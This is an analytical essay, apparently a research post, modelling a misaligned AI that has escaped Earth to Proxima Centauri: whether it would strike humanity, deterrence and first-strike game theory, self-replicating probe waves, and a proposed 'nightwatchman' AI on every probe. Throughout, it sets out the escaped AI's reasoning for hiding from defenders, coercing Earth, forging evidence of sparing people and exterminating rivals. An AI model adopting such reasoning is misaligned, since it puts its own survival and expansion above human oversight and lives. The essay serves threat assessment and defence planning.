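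Korhonen thinks that 100 to 200 years would probably be enough for humanity to gain its first permanent foothold in space, and that self-contained habitats in the outer solar system might survive an attack on Earth. A few survivors could eventually replace the population. Korhonen calculates that 5,000 people growing by 1 percent a year would number seven billion after little more than 700 years. It would actually take about 1,400 years at that rate, or about 700 at 2 percent.

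## Whether the AI would have a reason to attack

An AI that collected one percent of Proxima's light could gather enough energy in less than four minutes to launch a projectile as destructive as the dinosaur-killing asteroid, so the energy required would not deter it. It would refrain only if it had nothing to gain from an attack or if the risks outweighed the gains.

### What it might want

Lane, in *Self-Preservation and Information*, argues that any advanced civilisation would try to preserve itself and gather resources, because both help with almost any goal. Lane was writing about aliens, but the reasoning also fits an escaped AI, which might attack Earth out of fear or to take the Sun's resources. It might also threaten Earth to get something from people, or value harm for its own sake.

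Fear is the easiest motive to explain, because people could hunt the AI down or build another AI to do it. *But why would the AI kill us?*, a forum post about an AI that takes over Earth, suggests that such an AI would want to stop people from creating other AIs and would have little reason to leave clever opponents behind it.

An AI that only wanted to survive could spread to other stars, which would take far less energy than an attack. A craft that can deliver a 30-gram seed, launched by laser at 0.5c, carries about a millionth of the energy of the dinosaur-killing projectile. For a 500-tonne seed launched at 0.1c, the figure is below 0.3 percent. But spreading would not stop a rival from Earth from settling stars the AI wanted. If the rival eventually took half the galaxy, the escaped AI would lose tens of billions of stars, which is a much stronger reason to strike than fear for its own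 safety.

Taking the Sun is a weaker motive. A projectile brings nothing back, so the AI would still have to send settlers to use the Sun's energy, and people on Earth use almost none of its light. A commenter on the post guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Earth's share of sunlight, one part in 2.2 billion, falls in that range, and the proportional gain would shrink with each star the AI settled. Korhonen adds that anyone able to cross interstellar space must already know how to recycle nearly everything, and could do that at home more easily than they could raid an inhabited system.

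Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that an AI that seized power on Earth and did not care about people at all would probably kill them as a by-product of industrial expansion, for example by boiling the oceans. The AI might also kill many people to make the takeover easier. Neither reason applies to an AI that stays at another star.

The AI could threaten Earth to get something that only living people can give, such as a halt to work on rival AIs. But sending an ultimatum from Proxima Centauri and receiving the answer would take eight and a half years, and the message would reveal where the AI was and what it could do. If people refused, carrying out the threat would gain the AI nothing, because a ruined Earth could not comply. A wish to coerce Earth would therefore lead the AI to build a weapon and perhaps to demonstrate it on something small, but it would be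 a poor reason to destroy the planet.

An AI might also want to kill people, which Redwood Research lists as a possibility. The usual worry about misaligned AI is that it would be indifferent to people, and nobody has estimated how likely it is to hate them. Korhonen leaves out attacks driven by ideology, though he thinks even irrationally aggressive civilisations can probably be deterred. Deterrence would work on a hostile AI only if it also valued its own survival.

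### Korhonen's case against striking first

Korhonen's 2013 paper asks whether a civilisation that detected a neighbour would destroy it in case it became dangerous later. He concludes that a rational one probably would not. Like Gwern, he draws on American arguments for attacking the Soviet Union early, such as a study group's 1954 proposal to President Eisenhower to bring on a war deliberately. He makes seven assumptions:

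1. Both sides weigh risks against benefits.
2. A side that need not fear retaliation has little need to destroy the other.
3. Technology has practical limits, so nobody can make their homes invulnerable.
4. No defence works every time.
5. No attack is certain to achieve everything it aims at.
6. Neither side may be able to verify that the other is peaceful.
7. Nothing travels faster than light.

The second assumption may seem odd, since immunity usually makes aggression easier. Korhonen defends it with a table of outcomes:

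| | Victim can never be a threat | Victim can be a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Attacker is no safer | Victim may retaliate |
| Hold back | Attacker is no safer, but victim may cooperate | Victim may attack or cooperate |

Destroying a harmless neighbour makes nobody safer, and a neighbour dangerous enough to be worth destroying may be able to retaliate. But the table leaves out how a neighbour's abilities change over time. One that could attack in 50 years may be unable to retaliate today, so an attacker would have a reason to strike now and little to fear. Korhonen recognises this problem and compares paranoid aliens to the United States between the end of the Second World War and the first Soviet atomic bomb, but he relies on distance to remove the attacker's advantage.

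If a million civilisations were spaced evenly through the galaxy, neighbours would be about 200 light-years apart, and an attacker's information would be at least 400 years old when its weapons landed. With 100,000 civilisations, it would be almost 900 years old. In that time the victim could settle other worlds or overtake the attacker. The attacker might also misread what it saw. Korhonen imagines a sixteenth-century invader who sees the sails of pleasure boats off a modern resort and decides his war galleon has nothing to fear. An advanced civilisation might also build a primitive-looking decoy to draw out aggressors.

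Survivors are another problem, because they would know that an attacker was out there. Even if the attack reduced them to Stone Age technology, they might become dangerous again within some tens of thousands of years, which is not long for an attacker that wants permanent safety. The attacker could leave machines behind to hunt them down, but the attack would then require far more resources.

Other civilisations might see the attack and decide to destroy the attacker before it reached them. Korhonen thinks these witnesses would most likely be offshoots of the victim's species or the attacker's, since advanced species are probably rare. He doubts that anyone has enough experience to be confident about such risks, because an attacker could learn to judge them accurately only by surviving many wars.

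He combines the problems in one formula:

P(punished) = 1 − P(identified) × P(hit) × P(destroyed) × P(no witnesses)

The four probabilities on the right are that the attacker has found everything it needs to hit, that it hits those targets hard enough, that this permanently ends the victim's ability to retaliate, and that nobody else is able and willing to step in. If the attacker is 95 percent sure of each, its risk of punishment is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5 percent. At 90 percent each, the risk is 34 percent.

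Korhonen judges whether that would deter anyone by using a study of nuclear forces, which treated the ability to destroy any ten cities as a sufficient deterrent between the United States and Russia. The ten largest American cities held 24.5 million people, or 7.9 percent of the population, and other estimates of the necessary damage are lower. He concludes that an expected loss of 1 to 10 percent of everything the attacker has would be enough to deter it. The attacker would need to be 97.4 percent sure of each condition to reduce the risk of total loss to 10 percent, and 99.7 percent sure to reduce it to 1 percent.

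In the formula, every failure leads to retaliation, although Korhonen admits that survivors might be unable or unwilling to strike back. The formula also multiplies the four probabilities, which is right only if each is estimated on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. If each condition separately has a 95 percent chance of holding, the risk of at least one failure could be from 5 to 20 percent, depending on how often the failures coincide.

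A more serious omission is the danger of doing nothing. A frightened attacker has to weigh the risk of being punished for attacking against the risk of being destroyed by its neighbour if it doesn't. If punishment would also destroy it, an 18.5 percent risk of punishment is worth taking when the risk from the neighbour is higher.

### A neighbour that came from Earth

An escaped AI differs from Korhonen's aliens in ways that mostly weaken his argument. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, objected that his most dangerous neighbour, one that can build a weapon but cannot settle the galaxy, is unlikely because it would have to be close to Earth and at just the right stage of development. They added that if two civilisations were that close, there would probably be many more, so destroying one would not remove the threat.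 Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, use the same reasoning to reach the more hopeful conclusion that if there were many unseen civilisations and none had attacked Earth, something might be holding them back.

None of this applies to an escaped AI. It would be close to Earth and of about the same age because it came from there, and finding it at Proxima would not show how common aliens are.

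The AI would also know Earth's orbit, languages and history, and it could listen to Earth's broadcasts. If it attacked from Proxima at 0.9c, its information would be nine years old when the attack arrived, compared with 400 years in Korhonen's scenario. The next table applies his formula to the AI, assuming the AI is sure there are no witnesses.

| Case | Identified | Hit | Destroyed | No witnesses | Risk of punishment |
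|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korhonen's aliens | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 18.5% |
| AI against people on one planet | 100% | 95% | 95% | 100% | 9.75% |
| The same AI, less confident | 100% | 90% | 90% | 100% | 19% |
| AI against people with hidden habitats | 50% | 95% | 95% | 100% | 55% |

Knowing exactly what to hit lowers the risk only from 18.5 to 14.3 percent. Assuming that there are no witnesses lowers it further, to 9.75 percent. An AI with a single colony could lose everything, so even 9.75 percent would be enough to deter it by Korhonen's standard of an expected loss of 1 to 10 percent. If people had armed habitats that the AI had an even chance of missing, the risk would be above 50 percent. At present the risk is zero, because nobody on Earth could hit anything at Proxima. This also means that nobody on Earth could threaten the AI, so it would have a reason to strike only if it expected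 that to change.

Witnesses are harder to rule out than the table assumes. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, examines the "dark forest" argument, named after a novel by Liu, that a civilisation should strike any other it detects. Of 16 earlier treatments of the choice, ten assumed that everyone knows who else is out there. Dam drops that assumption and considers someone who wants to survive as long as possible and can strike a neighbour, collaborate with it or do neither. Suppose that striking is the best of the three when nobody else is around. It remains the best choice, whatever else the decision-maker believes, only if the chance that an unseen party will act is at most

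w = m / (m + a(n − 1)).

m is the extra survival time that striking would give if nobody else acted, a is the chance of surviving a quiet period, and n is the number of later periods. In one example, the neighbour is certain to attack in each of two later periods, and a is 0.9. Striking gives an expected 2.63 periods of life, against 1.91 for doing neither, so m is 0.72 and the threshold is 44.5 percent. Over 200 periods, the threshold falls to 3.9 percent.

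Above the threshold, Dam's result leaves open whether to strike, because some beliefs about the unseen parties would favour striking and others would not. The case for peace is limited in the same way. An AI that thought it was alone with humanity would be below the threshold, so the result would not restrain it over a short horizon. The result matters more for an AI that plans for millions of years or suspects that other AIs have escaped too. The steep fall in the threshold depends on the generous assumption that an unseen helper could make survival almost certain.

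Korhonen thinks the most dangerous civilisations are those that live in a single system but can build weapons that reach others, because one attack could destroy them. He includes colonies, which he expects to make their own decisions about war. This suggests the AI would be most afraid soon after it settled, when one attack could destroy everything it had.

But the AI would not yet have much to attack with. Starting from Armstrong's three gigawatts, an industry needs about 24 doublings before a year's output can launch a dinosaur-killing projectile by laser. Launching a 30-gram seed takes a millionth of the energy, so it needs about 20 fewer. The AI could therefore send out copies of itself long before it could wreck Earth. If it had ten colonies and a counterattack could destroy only one, a 9.75 percent risk of punishment would mean an expected loss of less than 1 percent of what it owns.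 By then it would have little to fear from Earth, but Earth would also have lost most of its power to deter an attack.

### The trap of mutual fear

Two sides that both prefer peace can still go to war if each expects the other to strike. Political theorists call this a Hobbesian trap. In *A Game of Stars*, Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) argue that contact with aliens would create such a trap, because radio signals alone cannot teach anyone what an alien language means. An AI from Earth would understand human language, but it would still have to decide whether to believe what people told it.

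Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* describes a game that fits this question. Each side can go all out or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0.4, and if both go all out, each gets 0.1. If only one goes all out, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. If a side thinks the other will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 0.4q to it and going all out is worth 0.1 + 0.2q, so it should hold back only if q is above one half. If going all out alone were worth 0.35 instead of 0.3, q would have to be above two thirds. Peace is the best result for both sides, but they fight if trust falls too low.

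Some advocates of an early attack on the Soviet Union reasoned that war was inevitable, so it should come while they could still win. Korhonen grants that the logic was mathematically sound, but it holds only if the yearly chance of war does not fall too quickly. At a constant 1 percent a year, the chance of war within a century is 63 percent. But if the yearly chance starts at 1 percent and halves every decade, the total chance never exceeds about 18 percent.

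Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, simulated this fear. In one experiment, a stronger civilisation believes that a weaker one may soon overtake it and has to choose whether to attack, hide or do nothing. Being destroyed scores −1. When attacking carried no penalty, the stronger side attacked every time. When attacking carried a penalty of 0.1 and each side knew that the other faced the same penalty, a stronger side that took the other's reasoning into account never attacked. Even if it fell behind, it had nothing to fear, because its rival would gain nothing by attacking. When each side thought there was an even chance that the other faced no penalty, the stronger side struck first in up to about 23 percent of runs, with a margin of error about as large as that figure. The weaker side chose to hide in roughly 30 to 50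 percent of runs.

The cost in the model mostly represents moral reluctance, which a misaligned AI might not have, but a risk of punishment would have much the same effect. On the model's scale, the 9.75 percent risk of destruction is equivalent to a cost of almost exactly 0.1. Kuusela and Roy assume that attacks arrive instantly and always destroy a weaker target completely, and Korhonen thinks an attacker can't count on either. Their result therefore probably overstates how attractive a first strike is, but it shows how much that depends on what each side believes about the other.

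If people expected the new colony to outgrow them, they would be the stronger side in this experiment, at least at first. The AI would then have good reason to hide in its early years, and people would be more suspicious if they found it hiding.

### Why a deal might not hold

Most disputes end in a settlement because fighting destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. Goldstein applies the standard model of such bargaining, developed by the political scientist James Fearon, to AI and humanity. If one side would win a war with probability p, and the war would destroy a fraction d of the prize, then war is worth p(1 − d) to that side and (1 − p)(1 − d) to its opponent. Both sides therefore prefer a peace that gives the first side any share between p(1 − d) and p(1 − d) + d. For example, if an AI had a 90 percent chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the prize, both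 sides would be better off with any deal that gave the AI between 72 and 92 percent.

A wide range of deals seems possible between an escaped AI and Earth. The AI would give up only one of the galaxy's more than 100 billion stars if it left people the Sun, and people who might otherwise lose Earth would probably accept a very small share of the rest. If a deal failed, it would be because the two sides disagreed about who would win a war or because neither trusted the other to keep the deal.

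If the two sides disagree about who would win, there may be no deal that both would accept. If each side thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the prize, each expects 56 percent of the prize from fighting, and no division can give both that much. Goldstein expects such misjudgments because AI abilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought a war with an AI before. Distance would make them worse, because each side would be judging the other's industry from light that left it years earlier.

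Trust is harder still when the balance of power is shifting. A side that expects to become weaker has no reason to believe its rival will keep today's bargain once the rival is stronger, so it may fight while it still can. Goldstein gives the example of Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues similarly that countries might attack a rival that was close to building superintelligence. An industry that doubles every year would shift the balance faster than anything in those precedents. According to work by Fearon that Goldstein cites, bargaining can often cope with a gradual shift, but a sudden one is more dangerous.

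If the two sides agreed not to build weapons, neither could easily check that the other was complying. The laser that sends out seeds can also launch projectiles, and an industry just large enough to power it would be too faint for telescopes to detect. Inspectors would take years to arrive, and their craft could be used as a weapon. Korhonen warns that a quiet civilisation might mistake an accidental collision with a harmless probe for an attack. The AI could transmit a copy of its program to prove its intentions, but nobody on Earth could be sure that the same program was running at Proxima.

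*Dark Forest Theory*, a formal version of the idea in Liu's novel, includes two conditions that apply here: no higher authority can enforce an agreement, and neither side can reliably tell whether the other is benign or hostile. The grim conclusion can fail if any one of the theory's conditions is removed, so trustworthy inspection would help even if nobody could enforce an agreement.

Distance makes it easier for a deal to set a boundary between the AI and humanity. Goldstein worries that a war between them would have no natural stopping places, since an AI may have no cities or civilians to spare in return for sparing human ones. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that islands make good boundaries because everyone can see where the land stops. Light-years of empty space around each star are at least as clear a boundary, so both sides could recognise the rule "each side keeps to its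 own stars" without negotiating it, though they would still have to divide the stars that neither had reached.

Goldstein's analysis covers only AI with roughly human levels of power. An AI much stronger than everyone on Earth combined would not need to bargain with people and would have little to fear from them, so whether it spared them would depend on its other goals.

### Reasons to spare its makers

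Redwood Research suggests two reasons why a misaligned AI with nothing to fear might still keep people alive. It might care about them slightly, or others might reward it for sparing them. The reward could come from aliens it met later. It could also come from agents it could never contact, if the AI predicted and respected their wishes and they predicted that it would. Philosophers call this acausal trade.

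An AI that expects to spread through the galaxy might also spare people to protect its reputation with aliens. It may one day meet another civilisation or its AI, which would have less reason to trust it if it had exterminated its own makers. The AI could not undo the extermination, whereas if it left people alone it could always change its mind. If the Sun is one star in 100 billion, and a bad reputation would make the AI lose 1 percent of everything it owned, sparing people would be worth it even if the chance of such a meeting were only one in a billion. An attack might also be hard to hide, since the light that spills past a sail would be visible far beyond the target.

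How an AI reacts to this argument depends on how it makes decisions. If it considers only what its actions cause, it will spare people only if it thinks somebody could find out and respond. If it treats its choices as evidence about the kind of agent it is, it could choose mercy or ruthlessness, since it might take either as a sign that it will succeed. If it assumes that agents who reason alike choose alike, it has more reason to be merciful, because by sparing its own makers it would in effect choose a universe where similar AIs also show restraint. Nobody knows which of these ways of making decisions an escaped AI would use.

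Nobody knows what the judges would want, either. They might not care about a species as weak as humanity, or might respect only strength. If the AI gives equal weight to meeting a judge who punishes killers and one who rewards them, the two possibilities cancel out, and the calculation with one star in 100 billion gives it no reason to spare humanity. Evidence that the AI had spared Earth might not convince the judges anyway. The AI would give up so little by leaving Earth alone that doing so would reveal little about its character, and a cunning AI could kill everyone and forge signs of life. Two AIs able to inspect each other's programs might not need such evidence, although letting a stranger inspect its program would be risky for either AI.

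The reputation argument for sparing Earth must also be weighed against the AI's fear of a rival. The AI would lose almost nothing by sparing Earth if people stayed there, but it could lose half the galaxy if they built another AI. Concern for its reputation would then have to outweigh the loss of billions of stars, which would require the chance of a bad reputation to be far higher than one in a billion. The AI could also let people live but forbid them to leave the solar system or build another AI, and enforce the ban with the weapon it had chosen not to use.

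## Whether its settlements would spread back to the Sun

An AI with no interest in attacking Earth could still ruin it by settling the solar system. Its self-replicating probes would head for every star system within reach that it had not yet used, including the Sun's. The Sun is the nearest star to Proxima apart from the other two stars of Alpha Centauri.

### How the wave moves

An expansion wave advances in hops. A probe flies to a star, builds a factory there and sends new probes to the next stars. If a hop covers h light-years, the probes fly at speed u and building takes T years, the wave moves at

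v = h / (T + h/u).

*Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016), a paper on copying errors in such probes, gives numbers for a slow case. Stars are five light-years apart, probes fly at 0.01c, and each factory needs 500 years. The flight also takes 500 years, so the wave covers five light-years every 1,000 years, which is 0.005c, or half the speed of the probes.

Probes travelling at 0.5c cut the flight to ten years, but the factory still needs 500 years, so the wave only doubles its speed. To gain more, the AI has to build faster or send its probes further. The last row of the table uses an example from *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes*, in which the hops are so long that building time hardly matters.

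| Probe speed | Hop in light-years | Building time | Speed of the wave | Time to cross the Milky Way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01c | 5 | 500 years | 0.005c | 20 million years |
| 0.5c | 5 | 500 years | 0.0098c | 10 million years |
| 0.5c | 5 | 5 years | 0.33c | 300,000 years |
| 0.01c | 100 | 1,000 years | 0.0091c | 11 million years |

Other estimates fall in a similar range. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), probes at 0.1c could reach the whole galaxy in 650,000 years, and the astronomer Michael Hart set an upper limit of two million years, allowing for a pause at each star. *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* cites the physicist Frank Tipler's range of four million to 300 million years. All of these estimates assume the stars lie in neat rows, but a real wave would zigzag and move somewhat more slowly.

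The Sun is a single hop from Proxima, so the AI's probes could reach it long before the wave of settlement crossed the galaxy. If the AI's factory took 500 years to launch its first probes, probes flying at 0.1c could reach the Sun 542 years after the AI landed. With an optimistic five years of building, they would arrive 47 years after the landing at 0.1c, or less than 14 years after it at 0.5c.

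Copying errors might stop a wave of settlement, but not soon enough to help Earth. In the Ceres paper's simulation, each copy works 5 percent less well than its parent, and production ends when performance falls to a tenth of the original. That happens after about 45 generations, some 225 light-years out. The paper calls this a toy model. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* treats copying errors as a smaller problem. It estimates that settling the galaxy would take about 400 billion copies, far fewer than the roughly 10^16 cell divisions in a human lifetime. The comparison is only partly reassuring, since some of those divisions lead to cancer.

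The wave might also leave gaps. In some models of how living settlers would spread, large regions stay empty because the settlers want pleasant planets or because many colonies never send anyone on. Kipping expects planet quality to matter much less for machines. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* adds that colonies in radio contact would notice an unexplored region and send more probes there. If the probes did skip the Sun, it would probably be because the AI had told them to, perhaps to protect its reputation or keep a bargain. Every later generation would have to obey the same order, and a copying error could delete it.

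### What arrival would mean

Kipping's model of such waves assumes only that a region stops producing observers once the wave has transformed it, so the wave need not be hostile. Kipping calls the spread an infection in a mathematical sense. *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* warns that imperfect self-replicating probes could, at worst, be fatal to humanity.

A probe that only copied itself and moved on might do almost no harm. Ten thousand copies of Freitas's probe, at ten million tonnes each with fuel, would use 100 billion tonnes of material, the mass of an asteroid less than five kilometres across. People might not notice. Ellery, who considers where alien probes might have left traces in the solar system, expects signs of asteroid mining to be hard to tell from the effects of natural processes. Ellery also argues that the Moon would be an ideal manufacturing base, where a probe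 could make nuclear reactors from local material.

If the probe stayed and kept growing, it would eventually compete with Earth for sunlight. A Dyson swarm inside Earth's orbit that caught one percent of the Sun's light, evenly in all directions, would take one percent of Earth's sunlight, enough by itself to cool the planet by about 2 °C. Fewer than seven further doublings would let the swarm catch all of the light. The collectors would re-emit much of the energy as infrared, which would slow Earth's cooling, but plants cannot grow on infrared. An AI that cared about people could arrange its collectors so that they never shaded Earth, but an indifferent one would have no reason to do so.

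Even if the AI left the sunlight alone, its presence in the Solar System would remove most of the protection that distance gives. A laser as far away as the Sun would need a mirror only three centimetres across to keep its spot as small as Earth, compared with 7.7 kilometres from Proxima. A habitat that changed its speed by ten metres a second would end up only about ten kilometres from where an attacker eight light-minutes away had aimed, compared with 2.7 million kilometres for an attacker at Proxima. Random orbits would therefore protect Wiblin's backup habitats much less. The AI would also have more recent information about Earth, only 1.3 seconds old from the Moon.

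### Catching the settlers

Settlers are easier to stop than projectiles. A seed, like the invasion ships between galaxies, has to brake, which uses fuel and produces light, and then start again from almost nothing.

The light a seed gives off while slowing down depends on its size. A 30-gram seed that slowed from 0.1c over a month would burn about 70 grams of fusion fuel and emit about eight megawatts on average. Even if all of that were visible light, a telescope as sensitive as Rubin could detect the seed only in the last two or three days, when it was within about two astronomical units. A 500-tonne seed would be 17 million times as bright, and the same telescope could follow it for the whole month. So defenders would probably spot heavy machinery approaching, but could easily miss a 30-gram seed.

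Defenders would get a second chance to stop the AI after it landed. A colony with one square kilometre of collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun, producing three gigawatts, would give off about as much heat as an asteroid 1.7 kilometres across near Earth's orbit, so at first it would look like one. The colony would need about 26 doublings to power a beam that doubled the energy Earth receives from the Sun. If it doubled every year, defenders would have about 26 years to find it, compared with 16 days' warning of a projectile from Proxima at 0.99c. Until then, they could destroy it with much smaller weapons than they would need against a projectile.

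Defenders would have to find every colony. A projectile does damage once, with the energy it had at launch, but a probe that nobody finds keeps growing until it can build weapons. The AI could also send about a million 30-gram probes for the energy of one large projectile.

Patrols could stop even a large number of seeds if they searched well enough. Suppose patrols have a 10 percent chance each year of finding any given colony, and a colony becomes dangerous after 26 years. Each colony then has a 6.5 percent chance of going unnoticed that long. If 100 seeds land, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.9 percent. If the patrols find 30 percent of colonies a year, that chance falls to about 1 percent. This simple model overstates the AI's chances, because colonies get easier to find as they grow. But no such patrols exist now, and people who stayed on Earth would have few ways to search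 the asteroid belt and fewer to attack anything they found there.

### Could such machines destroy a whole galaxy of settlements?

Jordan Stone, then a PhD student, argued in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) that the danger extends to civilisations of any size. Most weapons could wipe out only a civilisation confined to a few stars, because one that spread far enough would have survivors somewhere. In Stone's view, a weapon that copies itself removes this protection because it spreads too. Stone's example comes from the science fiction writer Charles Stross, who imagines one malicious civilisation releasing a single probe. The probe copies itself, builds giant lasers and fires at any planet that shows signs of technology, which keeps the galaxy empty of interplanetary civilisations for as long as there are stars to power the lasers. Stone considers such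 machines certainly possible and estimates a 75 percent chance that they would end a galactic civilisation.

Since one release would be enough, the danger grows with the number of settlements. Ord illustrated this in a comment on the post with invented numbers, giving each planet a 10 percent chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying all the others as well. With one planet, civilisation has a 10 percent chance of ending each century. The risk is lowest at six planets, around seven in a million, because all six are very unlikely to fail at once. It then rises, reaching 63 percent with a million planets. For the escape scenario, this is mainly a warning about the response, because if people raced an escaped AI to the stars by founding thousands of independent colonies, each colony could produce another rogue AI.

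Several readers thought defenders would win. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that Stross's probe kills civilisations before they have advanced technology, and that an advanced one could probably watch for the replicators' weapons and destroy them early. Finnveden also put the chance that attackers have the advantage in space below 50 percent, because a distant target can dodge, as Millidge also argues. A commenter called Sharmake wrote that a civilisation with even one Dyson swarm under construction is almost impossible to wipe out unless physicists are badly wrong about how the world works.

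In the original post, Stone took the opposite view and admitted that few people shared it. Stone could not imagine a defence against a probe that studies the defences, redesigns itself and can build any weapon. Stone thought defenders of a star system might have the advantage at first, but only until civilisations reached the scale of Kardashev II.

Stone and Sharmake therefore both regard the Dyson swarm as a turning point but draw opposite conclusions from it. Sharmake seems closer to the truth about settlers, because the swarm's owner already captures the sunlight that a newcomer needs, and even a clever seed of a few grams would have to outgrow an industry that uses a whole star. Stone is closer to the truth about beams, because a swarm around the Sun would not stop a beam from Proxima. Even one percent of that star's light, focused on Earth, would be 35,000 times as bright as sunlight.

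Stone has since changed position and now expects basic physics to favour defence, though it is hard to say by how much. Stone also thinks self-replicating craft may be easy to defend against, unless someone releases them in uninhabited space and they have time to grow in power. An escaped AI would fit that exception. Finnveden's reply has a similar gap because it covers only advanced civilisations, and a humanity that stayed on Earth would be more like the young civilisations that Stross's probe destroys.

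### A guard on every probe

Even if every star could defend itself, one badly behaved neighbour could still harm the others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, names three ways:

- **Racing for resources.** If anyone may keep whatever they can grab and defend, everyone has a reason to expand as fast as possible. They might burn much of the energy of the stars they reach just to launch faster probes. Forethought is unsure how large this waste would be, but worries that the race would favour those who want only to acquire and consume.
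- **Destroying everyone.** A civilisation might set off vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter it reached. The essay cites an estimate by Damon Binder of roughly 25 percent that anyone could ever trigger it deliberately.
- **Creating suffering.** A cruel or misguided civilisation could cause suffering on a scale far beyond anything on Earth, and its neighbours might be unable to stop it.

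An escaped AI could cause all three harms without attacking Earth or sending a probe to the Sun. A race would waste energy that people might have used. Vacuum decay started at Proxima would reach Earth in 4.24 years with no warning, although an AI that wanted to survive would only cause it by accident. The AI could also cause suffering, and the defence advantage that protected Earth from the AI would also protect the AI from anyone who wanted to intervene.

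Forethought argues that distant authorities could not punish such behaviour in time. News of a crime might take millions of years to travel between galaxies, and any neighbour able to respond would have good reasons not to intervene. The delay between nearby stars is only years, but that is still long by historical standards. The essay cites the observation that past empires held together with message delays of up to about three months.

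Its remedy is to require every probe that leaves the solar system to carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI with a narrow set of rules to enforce. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that does little more than protect people and property and enforce contracts. The nightwatchman would keep a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else in the new colony. It would monitor large industry and the creation of new AIs, stop anyone from building a weapon that threatened other stars, and let no probe leave without a copy of itself. Otherwise the inhabitants could live as they liked. Legitimate authorities could update the rules by radio, for instance after someone discovered a new way to destroy the universe.

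Forethought admits the plan has serious drawbacks. Bad rules might last forever. If all the nightwatchmen were identical, a single fault could put every colony at risk, but if they differed, it would be more likely that at least one had a flaw. The surveillance would have to be extensive. Forethought would probably oppose the plan unless engineers could guarantee that a nightwatchman enforced only its narrow rules, and nobody can guarantee that of any advanced AI today.

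The plan could not bind an AI that had already left, because that AI would not have taken a nightwatchman with it. Forethought acknowledges this in a note, warning that rogue systems "may be able to outrun or overpower a nightwatchman sent too late". If the AI were travelling to Proxima at 0.1c, a nightwatchman at 0.9c could arrive first if it left within 37 years of the AI's departure. But braking from that speed with the fusion rocket considered earlier would take more than 1,000 tonnes of craft and fuel for a 30-gram payload. If the AI arrived first and doubled its industry every year, a nightwatchman that landed ten years later with an equal seed would face an industry about a thousand times the size of its own.

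The rule would work only if someone enforced it at the launch site, inside the solar system, before any AI could leave without permission. After an escape, nightwatchmen could still stop human colonies from producing a second rogue AI, and a nightwatchman stationed at the Sun could run the patrols searching for the first AI's seeds.

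## How the danger changes with distance and time

Patrols and telescopes help only if they are ready before the AI can attack. The time to prepare them depends on how fast the AI can build and where it settles, and differs greatly between the outer solar system, a neighbouring star, and a distant star or galaxy.

### The outer solar system

An escaped AI might not reach another star. Ellery expects interstellar propulsion to become practical within about half a century, but thinks self-replicating machines may come earlier. An AI that escaped in the years between would have to build its industry in the solar system, probably well away from Earth. Neptune, for example, is 30 astronomical units from the Sun, and Voyager 2 took 12 years to get there.

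From that distance the AI could throw a comet or an asteroid. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* lists a redirected meteorite, along with the giant laser, as a weapon that could cause extinction. The engineer Dandridge Cole described the idea in a 1964 book, and in the 1990s the astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the worry that anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. But *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, an essay from the charity Founders Pledge, argues that the attacker has to hit a small moving target, while the defender only has to make the object miss.

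To drop a comet onto Earth from Neptune's distance, the AI would have to slow it by about four kilometres per second and then wait 30 years while it fell. If the comet had the mass of Lubin and Cohen's ten-kilometre asteroid, it would hit with 42 teratons, about 16 times the energy of the push, because the Sun's gravity would supply most of the energy. But a defender who pushed the comet a year before impact would need to change its speed by only 28 centimetres per second, less than a fourteen-thousandth of the AI's push. Ten years before impact, three centimetres per second would be enough.

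Even that is far beyond anyone today. In 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft rammed an asteroid moon about 160 metres wide and changed its speed by less than three millimetres per second. A year before impact, the comet would need a push some 30 million times as strong. An AI could also save effort by picking an object that already passes near Earth. Analysts at the RAND research institute, quoted in the Founders Pledge essay, thought an attacker who waited a month or two could routinely find asteroids that would strike with the energy of tens of kilotons to many megatons of TNT. That is enough to destroy a city but not humanity, and astronomers already track the vast majority of dangerous asteroids.

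The rule that deflecting is easier than aiming holds only for defenders who already have industry in space. If the AI split the comet into a thousand pieces, each a kilometre across, the defenders would have to push every one. If it buried a laser in the ice, as Gwern suggests, it could shoot down the craft they sent. The political scientist Daniel Deudney, whom the essay also discusses, points out that settlers in space have easier access to asteroids, while defenders on Earth have to climb out of a deep gravity well.

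The essay doubts that anyone would choose such a weapon, because it is slow and indiscriminate and a group that wanted to kill everyone could use engineered diseases instead. An escaped AI might not mind killing indiscriminately, and it could not easily spread a disease from Neptune. A stronger reason for doubt is that an AI able to move comets could probably build a laser. From Neptune, a mirror less than a metre wide would keep the beam's spot as small as Earth, though the laser would need a much larger surface to handle its power.

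Sunlight at Neptune is 900 times weaker than at Earth, so Armstrong's square kilometre of collectors would yield half a megawatt there instead of three gigawatts, and the AI would need 12 or 13 extra doublings to compensate. It could burn nuclear fuel instead, or move closer to the Sun, which would bring it closer to the defenders' telescopes. The defenders could also hit back quickly. Light from Neptune takes about four hours to reach Earth, and a projectile at 0.1c would reach Neptune in under two days, so the AI could not grow fast enough to survive a shot already on its way.

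### The earliest strike from another star

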